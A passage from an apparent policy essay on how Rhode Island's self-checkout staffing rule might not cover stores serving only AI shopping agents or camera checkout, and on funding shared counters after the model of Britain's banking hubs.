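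Rhode Island's staffing ratio applies only where a store runs self-checkouts, which the law defines as a process that lets shoppers scan, bag and pay without help. A grocer that closes its doors to shoppers and only packs orders placed by AI agents has no self-checkouts, so the law doesn't require it to have cashiers. A shop that uses cameras to detect what people pick up and charges them automatically might also be exempt, because nobody scans anything.

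None of these rules helps people who lose a counter because others have stopped using it, like the 79 customers of the hypothetical shop. Helping them would mean keeping a counter open at a loss, which someone would have to cover. Britain's banking hubs are the nearest model, because the banks that save money by closing branches pay jointly for the shared counter. A similar scheme for pharmacies could charge the companies that deliver tablets by post and use the money to keep one staffed counter in each town, though people would still need to be persuaded to go there.
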